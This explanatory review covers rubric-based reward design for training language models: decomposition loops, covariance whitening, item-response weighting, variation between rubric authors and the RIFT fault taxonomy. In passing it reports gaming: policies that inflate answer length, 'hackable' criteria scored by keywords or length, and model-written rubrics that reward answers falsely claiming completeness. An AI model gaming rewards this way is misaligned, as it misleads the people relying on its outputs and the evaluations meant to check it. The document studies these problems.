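Let Y be +1 if the first answer is really better and −1 if the second is. Each criterion casts a vote, and the rubric adds up the weighted votes. Shen and colleagues make two assumptions:

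1. Every criterion has a positive edge. On average, criterion k's vote equals μₖ when Y is +1 and −μₖ when Y is −1, with μₖ above zero. A criterion that is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% has an edge of 0.2.
2. The errors are limited and no two criteria duplicate each other. The error is the part of a vote that the true label doesn't explain. Its variance has an upper limit, its tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, and the correlation between any two criteria's errors stays below 1 in size.

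The first assumption fails if a criterion favours worse answers, which can happen even when an expert wrote it.

Let w be the list of weights, μ the list of edges and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each criterion's errors vary and how far they move together. The chance that the rubric picks the wrong answer then has an upper limit:

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−½ × (w·μ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw))

A good rubric makes the ratio (w·μ)²/(wᵀΣw) as large as possible. Adding criteria with a positive edge increases the numerator. The denominator is the variance of the weighted errors, which grows quickly when criteria err in the same direction. If Σ differs between the two values of Y, the larger error term applies.

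Suppose all m criteria have equal weights, the same edge μ, the same error variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between any two errors. The ratio becomes

mμ² ÷ (σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

The table uses an edge of 0.2 and a variance of 1. Its last column assumes that the total error follows a bell curve.

| Criteria | Correlation of errors | Ratio | Upper limit on wrong choices | Estimated right choices |
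|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.073 | 96% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.079 | 96% | 61% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 82% | 74% |
| 100 | 0 | 4 | 14% | 98% |

Using ten times as many criteria multiplies the ratio by ten when the errors are independent, but raises it by only 9% when their correlation is 0.5. With correlated errors, the ratio can't exceed μ²/(ρσ²) however many criteria the author adds. That limit is 0.08 here, the same as the ratio for two independent criteria.

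The upper limit on the error rate is too loose to predict a rubric's accuracy. A limit of 96% gives almost no information, since even a coin toss is wrong only half the time. The ratio is useful mainly for comparing rubrics.

Criteria can share errors even if they cover different subjects. A judge that favours long answers may pass long answers too readily on dosage, warning signs and tone. Adding a criterion about food and drink would widen the rubric's coverage, but the judge would make the same error on that criterion too.

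### Splitting, filtering and weighting

Shen and colleagues build each rubric in a loop:

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model writes two narrower ones.
3. A filter removes any criterion that favours an answer by Llama 3 8B, a small model, over one by GPT-4o.
4. Another filter removes a new criterion if it contradicts an existing one or if existing criteria already cover about 70% of its meaning.
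5. The loop repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

On JudgeBench, one of the two test sets, the rubrics grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20.

In one published example, a user who offers to speed up online shops' websites requests a sales email that is as short as possible. The initial rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final rubric has 30, including requirements for an analogy, case studies, industry statistics, revenue estimates in dollars, an outline of the process and the names of specific technologies. It no longer has a word limit, and only a vague criterion about concise language reflects the user's request for brevity. An email that met most of the other criteria would have to be long.

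The overlap filter also missed several near-duplicates. Two of the 30 criteria reward saying that faster sites rank higher in search results, and two others reward tailoring the email to the recipient's business. With equal weights, each of these points counts twice.

Splitting can also add unnecessary requirements when an answer only needs to be correct. In another prompt, there are ten apples today and someone ate one yesterday, and the question is how many are left. The loop added two criteria that reward stories about the apples. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may produce criteria based on accidental features of the sample answers, and they rely on the overlap filter and the stopping rule to limit this.

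The final step sets the weights. If a developer knew every edge, the best weights would be proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Finding the edges requires labels for which answers are better, so Shen and colleagues use weights that need only the covariance:

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) **1**

Here **1** is a list of ones. The matrix Σ^(−1/2) whitens the votes, meaning it converts them into uncorrelated scores with equal variance. The method then gives those scores equal weight.

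Suppose three criteria have equal edges and variances. Two reward the search-ranking point and have a correlation of 0.8, while the third is independent of both. With equal weights, the ranking point gets 67% of the total weight. Whitening lowers this to 60%, and the best possible weights lower it to 53%. If every pair of criteria has the same correlation, as in the table above, whitening leaves the weights equal, so it gains nothing.

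Whitening can also produce negative weights, which Shen and colleagues' definition of a rubric reward doesn't allow. For example, suppose a rubric has one broad criterion, such as "explains the benefits of a faster site", and four criteria for specific benefits that are uncorrelated with one another. If all five have the same variance and the broad criterion has a correlation of 0.45 with each of the others, its weight is −0.49 and each specific criterion's weight is 1.33. An email would then lose reward for explaining the benefits. The overlap filter should remove many such criteria, but the weighting formula doesn't prevent negative weights, so developers should check the signs before training.

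Estimating Σ also requires enough answers. A covariance matrix calculated from eight answers captures variation in at most seven independent directions. With 20 criteria, it would have no inverse, so using the formula would require more answers or a statistical correction.

### What Recursive Rubric Decomposition gained

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on two collections of answer pairs. JudgeBench contributes 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has 10,200 human choices between chatbot answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each of two judges chose the right answer.

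| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Full loop, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Full loop, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

GPT-4o judged answers less accurately with rubrics written from the prompt alone than with no rubric, and on JudgeBench it did worse than guessing. Ties may explain part of this. An answer wins only if its rubric score is strictly higher, so two answers that meet the same generic criteria tie. Counting those ties as errors would push accuracy below 50%.

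On JudgeBench, most of GPT-4o's improvement came from showing sample answers to the rubric writer, which added 23.9 points. The loop then added 3.2 points and whitening 3.3. With 350 pairs, each score has a margin of about ±5 points, so these two smaller gains are uncertain. PPE gives firmer evidence because it is much larger, and on it the loop added 6.5 points for GPT-4o and whitening added 2.5.

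The source of the sample answers also mattered. Four of the eight came from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. When all eight came from GPT-4o, accuracy with whitened weights fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. With equal weights it fell to 57.4%, barely above the result without a rubric. The instructions forbid criteria that answer the question directly, but a criterion based on Gemini's answers can still contain knowledge that GPT-4o lacks, so some of the gain may come from Gemini rather than from better-designed criteria.

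Both judges date from 2024, and stronger judges may have less to gain. Weng and colleagues' results, from a different method, suggest the same. Their rubrics beat the overall mark by 72.2 to 66.3 with the older Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge, but the overall mark scored higher with the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

Another doubtful assumption behind the filter that compares GPT-4o with Llama 3 8B is that the stronger model's answer is better on every criterion. If GPT-4o writes the longer email, the filter could throw out a criterion for brevity even though the user wanted a short email. Shen and colleagues recognise that the assumption can fail for brevity, caution, honest uncertainty and refusals, and they recommend switching the filter off in such cases or comparing several strong models.

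### The 160% gain in reward

Shen and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 4,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers. The full method raised Qwen's reward by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for simpler rubrics.

These percentages describe the training reward, and Shen and colleagues don't say whether they measured every method's reward with the same rubrics. If each model's reward came from its own rubrics, the percentages aren't comparable, because a harder rubric gives a lower starting score and leaves more room for relative growth. A model that goes from 0.25 to 0.65 improves by 160%, while one that starts at 0.80 can improve by at most 25%. The loop makes rubrics harder on purpose by splitting criteria that several strong answers meet.

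Separate benchmarks allow a fairer comparison. BiGGen Bench tests a range of general abilities, and HealthBench-Hard contains the hardest HealthBench conversations. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark and model | Before training | Rubrics written with sample answers | Full loop, equal weights | Full loop, whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGGen Bench, Qwen | 77.9 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| BiGGen Bench, Llama | 67.0 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
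| HealthBench-Hard, Qwen | 55.9 | 59.3 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| HealthBench-Hard, Llama | 37.1 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 49.3 |

The full method beat the simpler rubrics by 2.1 to 4.2 points. On HealthBench-Hard, the loop with equal weights added less than one point. Liu and colleagues' training runs with two judges differed by several points for no obvious reason, so any one of these gains could be due to chance. Still, the full method scored higher in all four comparisons, and whitening helped in each.

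### Estimating difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, is another way to combine verdicts. It uses the record of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is, how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, and how able each candidate is. A plain count of correct answers would treat every question alike. Yazdani and colleagues apply the theory to rubrics, treating criteria as the questions and the policy's answers as the candidates.

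Their model gives the chance that answer i meets criterion j as

P(met) = Φ(aⱼ × (zᵢ − bⱼ))

The quality of the answer is zᵢ. The criterion's difficulty, bⱼ, is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. Its discrimination, aⱼ, is how steeply that chance rises with quality. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability.

A neural network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the criterion's text and the prompt. GPT-5.5 then judges the answers, and the method estimates each answer's quality as the value that best explains its verdicts, with a prior that most answers are near average. That estimate replaces the weighted sum as the GRPO reward. After every training step, the method updates the network with the new verdicts, because criteria become easier to meet as the policy improves.

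The new reward can rank answers very differently from the author's points. In the fever rubric, for example, plain language might be easy (difficulty −1), a dose average (0) and signs for urgent care hard (+1), with a discrimination of 1 for every criterion and a prior variance of 1. Each answer below meets two of the three criteria.

| Criteria met | Reward from points | GRPO signal | Inferred quality | GRPO signal |
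|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, plain language | 0.5 | −1.34 | 0.34 | +0.44 |
| Urgent signs, plain language | 0.7 | +0.27 | 0.37 | +0.94 |
| Urgent signs, dose | 0.8 | +1.07 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The answer with both the dose and the urgent signs has the most points but the lowest inferred quality. Under the model, failing an easy criterion such as plain language is strong evidence of a poor answer. But the rubric gives plain language only 2 points because it matters less for the child than the other two criteria. Difficulty and discrimination describe how a verdict relates to the other verdicts, not how much the requirement matters to the user. Meeting an extra criterion always raises the inferred quality if the other verdicts stay the same, so points and inferred quality can rank two answers in opposite orders only when each answer meets a criterion that the other misses.

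The model also shows how much information a criterion loses as it saturates. Fisher information measures how much a verdict is expected to reveal about an answer's quality. For a given discrimination, it is highest when the answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. At 95% it is about a third of that maximum, and at 99% about a ninth. By this measure, Shen and colleagues' loop splits criteria too early, because a criterion that three or four of eight answers meet is close to its most informative. The narrower replacements may be so hard that a small policy's answers rarely meet any of them.

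Yazdani and colleagues use the same measure to reduce the amount of judging. Their method picks the criterion expected to be most informative about the current group, judges it, updates the quality estimates and picks the next. When it judged only half of the criteria, the trained policy met almost the same share of criteria as one trained with a weighted sum over the full rubric. The average training step took 23.5% to 28.7% less time on the medical and science data.

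When every criterion was judged, training with inferred quality gained little over training with a weighted sum. Qwen3.5-4B met an average of 75.1% of criteria across four datasets with inferred quality, and 73.4% with the weighted sum. Inferred quality lowered the result by 0.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-2B and raised it by 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure comes from a single training run. The test also counts criteria met, so it doesn't measure whether inferred quality matches people's judgments of which answers are better.

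Estimating discrimination separately for each criterion did little to improve predictions of verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the answer's other verdicts. They scored the predictions by how often a "met" case ranked above a "not met" case, so guessing would score 50%. Averaging the other verdicts scored 69.3%, the model with equal discrimination scored 79.4% and the full model scored 79.5%. When they compared different answers on the same criterion, all three methods scored 65.8%. Knowing that some criteria are harder than others therefore helps predict verdicts overall, but not which answer will pass a given criterion.

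### Shared quality or shared error

Yazdani and colleagues also added errors to the verdicts and checked how closely each reward still matched the training signal from an error-free count of criteria met. Here they fitted the difficulty and discrimination to each rubric instead of predicting them from text. At an error level of 20%, inferred quality preserved the signal better than a plain count did, by 1.3 to 5.1 points of similarity, in four tests that concentrated the errors on some of the criteria. Erratic verdicts on one criterion no longer follow the verdicts on the others, so the model can give them less influence.

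The plain count did better, by 0.8 to 1.2 points, when errors fell evenly on all criteria or when the judge was lenient towards longer answers. When errors fall evenly, there are no more reliable criteria for the model to weight more heavily. Leniency towards length raises many verdicts on the same answer together, as real quality would. This leniency matters in practice because the policies that Liu and colleagues trained roughly doubled or tripled the length of their answers. In Yazdani and colleagues' training runs, though, training on inferred quality led to shorter answers than training on points, on every dataset and with every policy.

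The two methods treat correlated criteria in opposite ways. Whitening reduces their weight because it treats them as repetition. Item response theory can give them a high discrimination because it assumes that they are correlated only through the quality of the answer. Unlabelled verdicts aren't enough to determine which interpretation is right. Two criteria may agree because good answers tend to meet both, because they require nearly the same thing, or because the judge makes the same mistake on both.

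Similar wording gives some indication that criteria overlap. Yazdani and colleagues found that inferred quality explained 72.8% to 85.3% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the share with unexplained dependence was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than chance would produce. Among the least similar pairs, it was within 0.7 points of chance. Near-duplicates therefore still count twice in the inferred quality, so a rubric writer should merge them before fitting the model. In the email rubric, the two search-ranking criteria would be the first to merge.

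That rubric has another problem, which merging them would not solve. Yazdani and colleagues' model requires every criterion to become easier to meet as quality rises. An email with case studies, statistics and a description of the process meets more of the 30 criteria, but it is less likely to stay under 100 words. If the author restored the word limit, no single scale of quality could fit both the limit and the other criteria. For rubrics with such trade-offs, Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several kinds of quality separately, but they have not yet tried this.

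## How much depends on who writes the rubric

A different author would probably have kept the word limit in the email rubric. Two competent authors can also write different rubrics without either making a mistake. Suppose a second physician writes a rubric for the fever question. She keeps the signs for urgent care (5 points) and the dose (3), but gives the last 2 points for advice on fluids instead of plain language. One answer names the urgent signs in plain language, and another names them in technical language and recommends fluids. The first answer scores 0.7 on the original rubric and 0.5 on the new one, while the second scores 0.5 and 0.7. Even with a perfect judge, the choice of physician would decide which of the two answers training makes more likely.

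In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) treat rubric writing as a sampling problem. A knowledgeable reviewer could check many requirements in any task, and a rubric contains only some of them. A score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion, or because the rubric's author left out a requirement or added one that the task doesn't impose.

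### One model, three rubrics

Gerek and colleagues at Faros AI used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues from twelve Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that a correct code change, or patch, must pass. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the project as it was before the fix and wrote roughly ten yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 then judged each patch by reading it, without running the code.

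For 100 of the tasks, the researchers ran the rubric writer three times with the same model, prompts and settings. They chose four patches per task, and GPT-5.4 judged each patch five times under each rubric.

| | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Kendall's tau for the order of the four patches | 0.96 | 0.73–0.75 |
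| Tasks with all four patches in the same order | 63 of 100 | 33–37 of 100 |

Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments under one rubric. The last row probably understates the difference, because the 63 tasks kept their order in all five runs, while the figures for new rubrics compare only two rubrics at a time and use scores averaged over five judgments.

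The three sets of rubrics were almost identical in summary, averaging 10.4 to 10.5 criteria, and the share of weight on each of four broad headings, such as unwanted side effects, differed by at most half a percentage point. They were also about equally good on average. The chance that a rubric scored a passing patch above a failing one for the same task was 84%, 84% and 82%. But these averages don't show how much the rubrics differed on individual tasks. A rubric that did well on one task often had a weaker counterpart in another set, and the correlations between sets were only 0.58 to 0.74.

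GRPO cancels out a rubric's overall harshness, but not differences in how it ranks the answers. Across the 1,451 patches that other systems submitted for these tasks, tau between two rubrics was about 0.67. If there were no ties, the rubrics would rank about one in six pairs of patches in opposite orders. The patches came from fifteen systems that solved between 25% and 79% of the tasks they attempted. Answers that a single policy writes to one prompt are usually closer in quality, so changing the rubric could reorder more of them.

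Repeating the judgment with the same rubric does little to reduce this error. If the averages in the table behave like ordinary standard deviations, a score from one rubric and one judgment has an error of about 0.083, and five judgments with that rubric would reduce it only to 0.081. Using two rubrics with one judgment each would reduce it to 0.059, and using five would reduce it to 0.037. A new rubric cost about 25 cents and a judgment half a cent, but a developer can reuse the rubric whenever the prompt comes up again. Reusing only one rubric is risky, though, because an omission from it misdirects the policy in the same way on every pass through the training data, while the judge's random errors change from pass to pass.

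These figures come from one rubric writer and one judge, on Python code. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering raised the variation between its repeated judgments to 0.030, which would bring the ratio below three if the variation between rubrics stayed the same. The ratio also doesn't measure the effect of changing the judge. In Raghavendra and colleagues' coding benchmark, different judges disagreed with each other far more than one judge did with itself, so the choice of rubric writer doesn't necessarily cause more variation than the choice of judge.

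### What people include and models leave out

Three rubrics from one model can all lack the same requirement. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps by comparing models' rubrics with people's on 1,147 pairs of answers. They chose difficult pairs from existing collections that record which answer is better. A pair counted as difficult if the instruction combined several requirements, if the worse answer looked more impressive (for instance, by being at least 1.5 times as long as the better one), or if judge models made at least two reasoning errors about the pair.

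Two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their drafts and kept only criteria that had consensus. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six criteria. The table shows how often a judge chose the better answer, in percent.

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric by the judge itself | Rubric by people |
|---|---|---|---|
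| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

All seven judges tested did 22 to 28 percentage points better with rubrics written by people than with their own. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the lack of sample answers made prompt-only rubrics worse than no rubric for GPT-4o. But this can't be the whole reason models write weaker rubrics, because the human annotators had no sample answers either.

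Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller test to separate the effect of who writes the rubric from the effect of who applies it. They had people and Gemini judge 100 of the pairs with both kinds of rubric.

| Rater | Rubric by people | Rubric by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Performance fell about 30 points when Gemini wrote the criteria instead of people, compared with 7 to 9 points when Gemini replaced a person as the rater. The human raters could presumably tell which answer was better on their own, but they did only slightly better than guessing when they had to follow Gemini's criteria.

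The selection of pairs exaggerates the gap. A model that turns an instruction into a long list of things to include will tend to favour long, polished answers, and the researchers looked for pairs in which such answers are worse. This also explains how two judges could do worse than chance without a rubric. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the fuller answer is more often better.

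*GenRubric* (2026) offers a comparison without this selection. It covers 700 questions about healthcare, finance, law and research that have expert rubrics. For each question, the study ranked eight models' answers twice, once with an expert's rubric and once with a rubric written by Qwen3.5-397B. Tau between the two rankings was 0.24, compared with about 0.67 between rankings from two rubrics by the same model in the coding study. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that rankings change more when a model replaces the expert than when the same model writes a second rubric.

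In *RubricBench*, models' rubrics often took instructions too literally. One user asked for Java code that converts database queries from one language to another and handles "all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to state that this is unrealistic and specify which cases it covers. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and coverage of "all the cases", so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to be complete over an honest partial solution. Another user asked what "120000 for 30 year" would yield in savings, without giving an interest rate. The annotators wanted the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic of an answer that assumed 3%.

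The same habit is most damaging in safety cases, where the better answer may be a refusal. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 25% to 29% of these cases with its own rubrics, and in 89% to 91% with rubrics written by people. Its own rubrics gave credit for details that the user should not have received.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tested five automatic methods of writing rubrics. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of their own criteria matched none. The researchers call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but a criterion that the annotators left out isn't necessarily wrong. Rubric length also explains part of the rate. If a method writes 15 criteria and the human rubric has five, one-to-one matching leaves ten unmatched even if the method finds all five. The method with the shortest rubrics, at 4.4 criteria on average, is therefore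 a fairer test. It recovered 35% of the human criteria, and 54% of its own matched none.

Writing more rubrics with the same model didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% as the number of sampled rubrics rose, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32. With only two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%. Combining several rubrics can reduce the random variation that Gerek and colleagues measured, but it can't add a requirement that the model never writes.

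### When people revise a model's rubric

Human revision mostly made model-written rubrics stricter in *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents to use software tools safely. GPT-5.1 writes a rubric for each task, covering the choice of tools, their inputs, the final response and helpfulness. For 200 tasks, the researchers corrected by hand any criteria that were ambiguous, too permissive, inconsistent or mistaken about the tools available. The same eight attempts at each task usually scored lower under the revised rubrics than under the originals.

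This affects GRPO only if the revision lowers the scores of some attempts at a task more than others. The average scores that Loye and colleagues compared don't show how often that happened.

On a scale from −1 to 1, scores from GPT-5.1's original rubrics differed by 0.115 on average from scores from the versions humans had carefully corrected. Scores from five new sets of GPT-5.1 rubrics differed from one another by 0.120 on a similar measure. Running the model again therefore changed scores about as much as human correction did, though the researchers read this as a sign of stability. Hardly any of the variation can come from a judge, because a program checks every kind of criterion except whether the agent refused.

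GPT-5.1's rubrics were closer to the revised rubrics than Gemini 3 Pro's or Qwen3.5's were. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 writes better rubrics, because the revised rubrics were edited versions of its text.

An author's wording can also show how strict their criteria are. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the text of a rubric alone predicts a judge's verdicts better than chance on HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. Some of this is expected because demanding criteria fail more answers, so the result doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers.

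### Using one model's rubric with another model

Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, asked language models to define their own criteria and score texts with them. They found that the models were consistent with themselves but not with one another. Open models such as Llama agreed less with other models than GPT-4o did. They also found that scoring was less reliable on tasks that depend on factual knowledge.

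This consistency is compatible with the variation among the three coding rubrics, because a model can apply its own criteria consistently and still write different ones next time. It may also reuse the same broad headings but choose different details under each, as happened with the coding rubrics.

Chen and colleagues infer from these results that developers shouldn't write a rubric once and use it with every model. That may be too strong for specific criteria, since GPT-5.4 ranked a passing patch above a failing one more than 80% of the time using the coding rubrics Claude wrote. Having the same model write and apply the rubric doesn't guarantee good judgments. The judges in *RubricBench* scored at least 22 points lower with their own rubrics than with rubrics written by people. A judge may interpret its own criteria correctly and still miss what they leave out.

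### Giving the author more to work from

Showing a model a good and a bad answer can improve the rubrics it writes. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a language model the prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. The model writes hard rules, which come directly from the prompt, and principles, which describe why the preferred answer is better. It then reads the rubric with both answers and predicts which one people preferred. The researchers discard the rubric if the prediction is wrong.

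For a prompt that asks for a character sketch in "fewer than two paragraphs", a rubric of this kind makes the limit a hard rule and treats vivid imagery as a principle. Two other reward models chose a longer, more colourful answer that broke the limit. The trained judge checked the limit first and chose correctly.

Discarding rubrics that fail on one pair is a fairly weak filter, because the model may pick the right answer even with a useless rubric. Suppose half of the rubrics are good and lead to the right choice 90% of the time. The rest are useless, but the model still chooses correctly 60% of the time with them. After filtering, only 60% of the remaining rubrics are good. Requiring the right choice on three separate pairs would raise that to 77%, if the errors are independent. It would also remove some rubrics that fit one pair by accident.

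The method also depends on correct labels. For the science and medical prompts, Liu, Xu and colleagues took the labels from other reward models. If those models prefer long answers, the rubric writer will look for reasons the longer answer is better, and the filter will keep rubrics that supply them.

On ten tests of reward models, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these rubrics averaged 68.5. The same base model averaged 58.9 when it wrote and applied rubrics without this training. The researchers trained both the rubric writer and the judge, so the gain of 9.6 points doesn't show how much the contrast or the filter contributed.

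Another way is to show the model human-written rubrics for similar questions before it writes a new one, as the system described in *RubricRAG* (2026) does. Models wrote sensible but generic criteria without these examples, and seeing them brought the rubrics closer to human ones. The resulting scores also correlated better with scores from human rubrics. For the fever question, the system might find a rubric about a child with a cough that requires the answer to mention signs that call for urgent care, and the model could adapt that requirement. This only works if experts have already written rubrics for similar questions. *RubricRAG* also reports that greater similarity to a human rubric didn't always improve evaluation, so developers have to test the scores as well as the text.

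A rough outline from people may be enough to help. Of the five methods in *RubricBench*, the one that started from broad criteria chosen by people recovered 54% of the human requirements, the highest share. Two methods with rubrics of similar length recovered 40% and 48%.

For some tasks, models may be able to generate the right criteria but not select them. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) draws many candidate criteria from the documents of a legal task, then selects a smaller set. It reports that the main limit is ranking the candidates rather than generating them. If that holds elsewhere, an expert could save time by choosing from a long list, provided the list contains everything important.

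### Experts differ too

The human rubrics in *RubricBench* had advantages over a single expert's, because two people wrote each one and a third removed whatever was subjective, ambiguous or inessential. The need for a reviewer suggests that the drafts sometimes differed. Knowing how much they differed would help interpret the models' results, because a recovery rate of 50% looks much less poor if one annotator recovers only 60% of another's criteria.

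Even the merged rubrics involve choices that another expert could reasonably reject. In the savings example, the annotators ruled out any calculation based on a guessed interest rate. Many people would prefer an answer that calculates a figure at 3%, states that assumption and asks for the actual rate. *RubricRAG* similarly notes that physicians' answers don't always satisfy rubrics that other physicians wrote.

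Tests written by human programmers can also require too much or too little. In the coding study, one issue reported a crash when a user entered a year outside the permitted range. The tests required the repaired code to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentioned. Thirteen of the fifteen systems extended the existing error handling to return the same kind of fallback the code already used for other bad input. All fifteen failed the tests, but nine of the thirteen got full marks on the model's rubric, which seems fairer.

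Another issue was a request to stop using a table's default sort order when grouping the results of a database query. One patch also dropped sort orders that the user had explicitly requested. It passed the tests, but a criterion in the model's rubric caught the fault. The patch scored only 0.083 on the rubric, though most of the penalty came from other criteria, some of which required the official solution's method.

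A fair comparison would have two experts write separate rubrics for the same prompts, score the same answers with both, and compare the differences in scores with those between two rubrics from one model. It would also show how much an expert adds beyond a second run of the model. Gerek and colleagues point out that experts can find omissions only if they list the requirements before seeing the model's rubric, because checking its criteria can't reveal what is missing.

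## Testing and repairing a rubric before it is used

A developer can look for faults in a rubric before training starts. The easiest check is to compare its text with the task, which can expose vague terms, gaps and badly chosen weights. Having several judges apply the rubric to sample answers takes more work, but it shows where they read it differently. Both checks can locate a weak criterion, but deciding what that criterion should say is harder, because the judges may all agree on a reading that people would reject.

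### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Aich, Qi and colleagues at Snorkel AI present RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy), a checklist for the first kind of check, in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. They built it from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. Experts criticised the rubrics in four rounds, a language model proposed categories from their comments, and the experts revised the categories until new rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault.

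| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | An evaluative term has no anchor | "The advice is appropriate" |
| Ungrounded verification | The rater must check a fact but has no answer or method | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices, with no list of totals |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | 10 points for a summary that is clear, accurate, concise and engaging |
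| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the prompt requires | The user wants a subject line, but the rubric scores only tone and grammar |
| Rigid | The criterion is stricter than the prompt | Requires one particular Python library for reading a file |
| Redundant criteria | Several criteria reward the same thing | Separate points for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Hackable | An answer can score highly by inflating something superficial | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
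| Misaligned | The criterion serves a different goal | Requires academic citations in a haiku |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points outweigh failure on the main one | 5 points for a memo's filename, 1 for its recommendation |

The first three modes make raters disagree. The other six are failures of content validity, meaning the criteria don't match what the task requires.

The first version of RIFT had eight failure modes. It combined rigid and misaligned criteria, had no mode for weights, and included "low signal", for rubrics that give good and bad answers nearly the same score. The current version omits low signal, so developers have to check for it separately by scoring sample answers, because the rubric's text alone may look fine. For instance, every LLM-written essay got full marks on the Korean spelling criterion.

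### What a panel considers essential

In 1975, C. H. Lawshe published a formula for turning experts' opinions of a test item into a number, and Aich and colleagues apply it to criteria. Each expert on a panel says whether the criterion is essential to the task. The content validity ratio (CVR) is then

CVR = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the criterion essential. It runs from −1, if nobody does, to +1, if everybody does. Suppose five physicians vote on the fever rubric:

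| Criterion | Weight | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that call for urgent care | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Dose by body weight | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Plain language | 2 | 1 | −0.6 |

The two criteria with a positive CVR form the core of the rubric. The weights put the criteria in the same order as the votes, so the rank correlation is 1. If the author had given plain language 5 points and the urgent signs 2, the correlation would be −1, and the rubric would give the most points for what the physicians consider least important.

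A related statistic is the largest share of points an answer can keep after failing one core criterion. Here it is 70%, for an answer that gets only the dose wrong. This share rises with the length of the rubric. With 20 equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails only one core criterion keeps 95% of its points.

The experts vote only on the criteria they are given, so their votes can't reveal a missing one. A criterion with a high content validity ratio (CVR) may still be of little use for training if nearly every answer meets it.

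### Planting faults in expert rubrics

Aich and colleagues tested whether such measurements can identify what is wrong with a rubric. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional work and half for command-line tasks, and planted one kind of fault at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did most of the rewriting. To make a rubric hackable, for example, it replaced real requirements with checks for keywords, headings or length. Planting each of eight faults in half of the criteria gave 480 faulty rubrics, and lighter and heavier versions for 15 of the tasks gave another 240, for a total of 720. They tested a ninth fault, bad weighting, separately.

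GPT-5.5 provided the judgments behind 17 measurements of each rubric, including the average CVR, the number of criteria, their relevance to the task and the overlap in their wording. It also simulated the expert panel by inventing five specialists for each task, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic for one on emergency heart care, and voting as each of them. Three other models reproduced the largest drops in CVR, so these drops don't depend on GPT-5.5, but agreement among models doesn't show that real experts would agree.

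A simple statistical classifier using these measurements identified the planted fault in 75.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was correct in 56.7% of cases.

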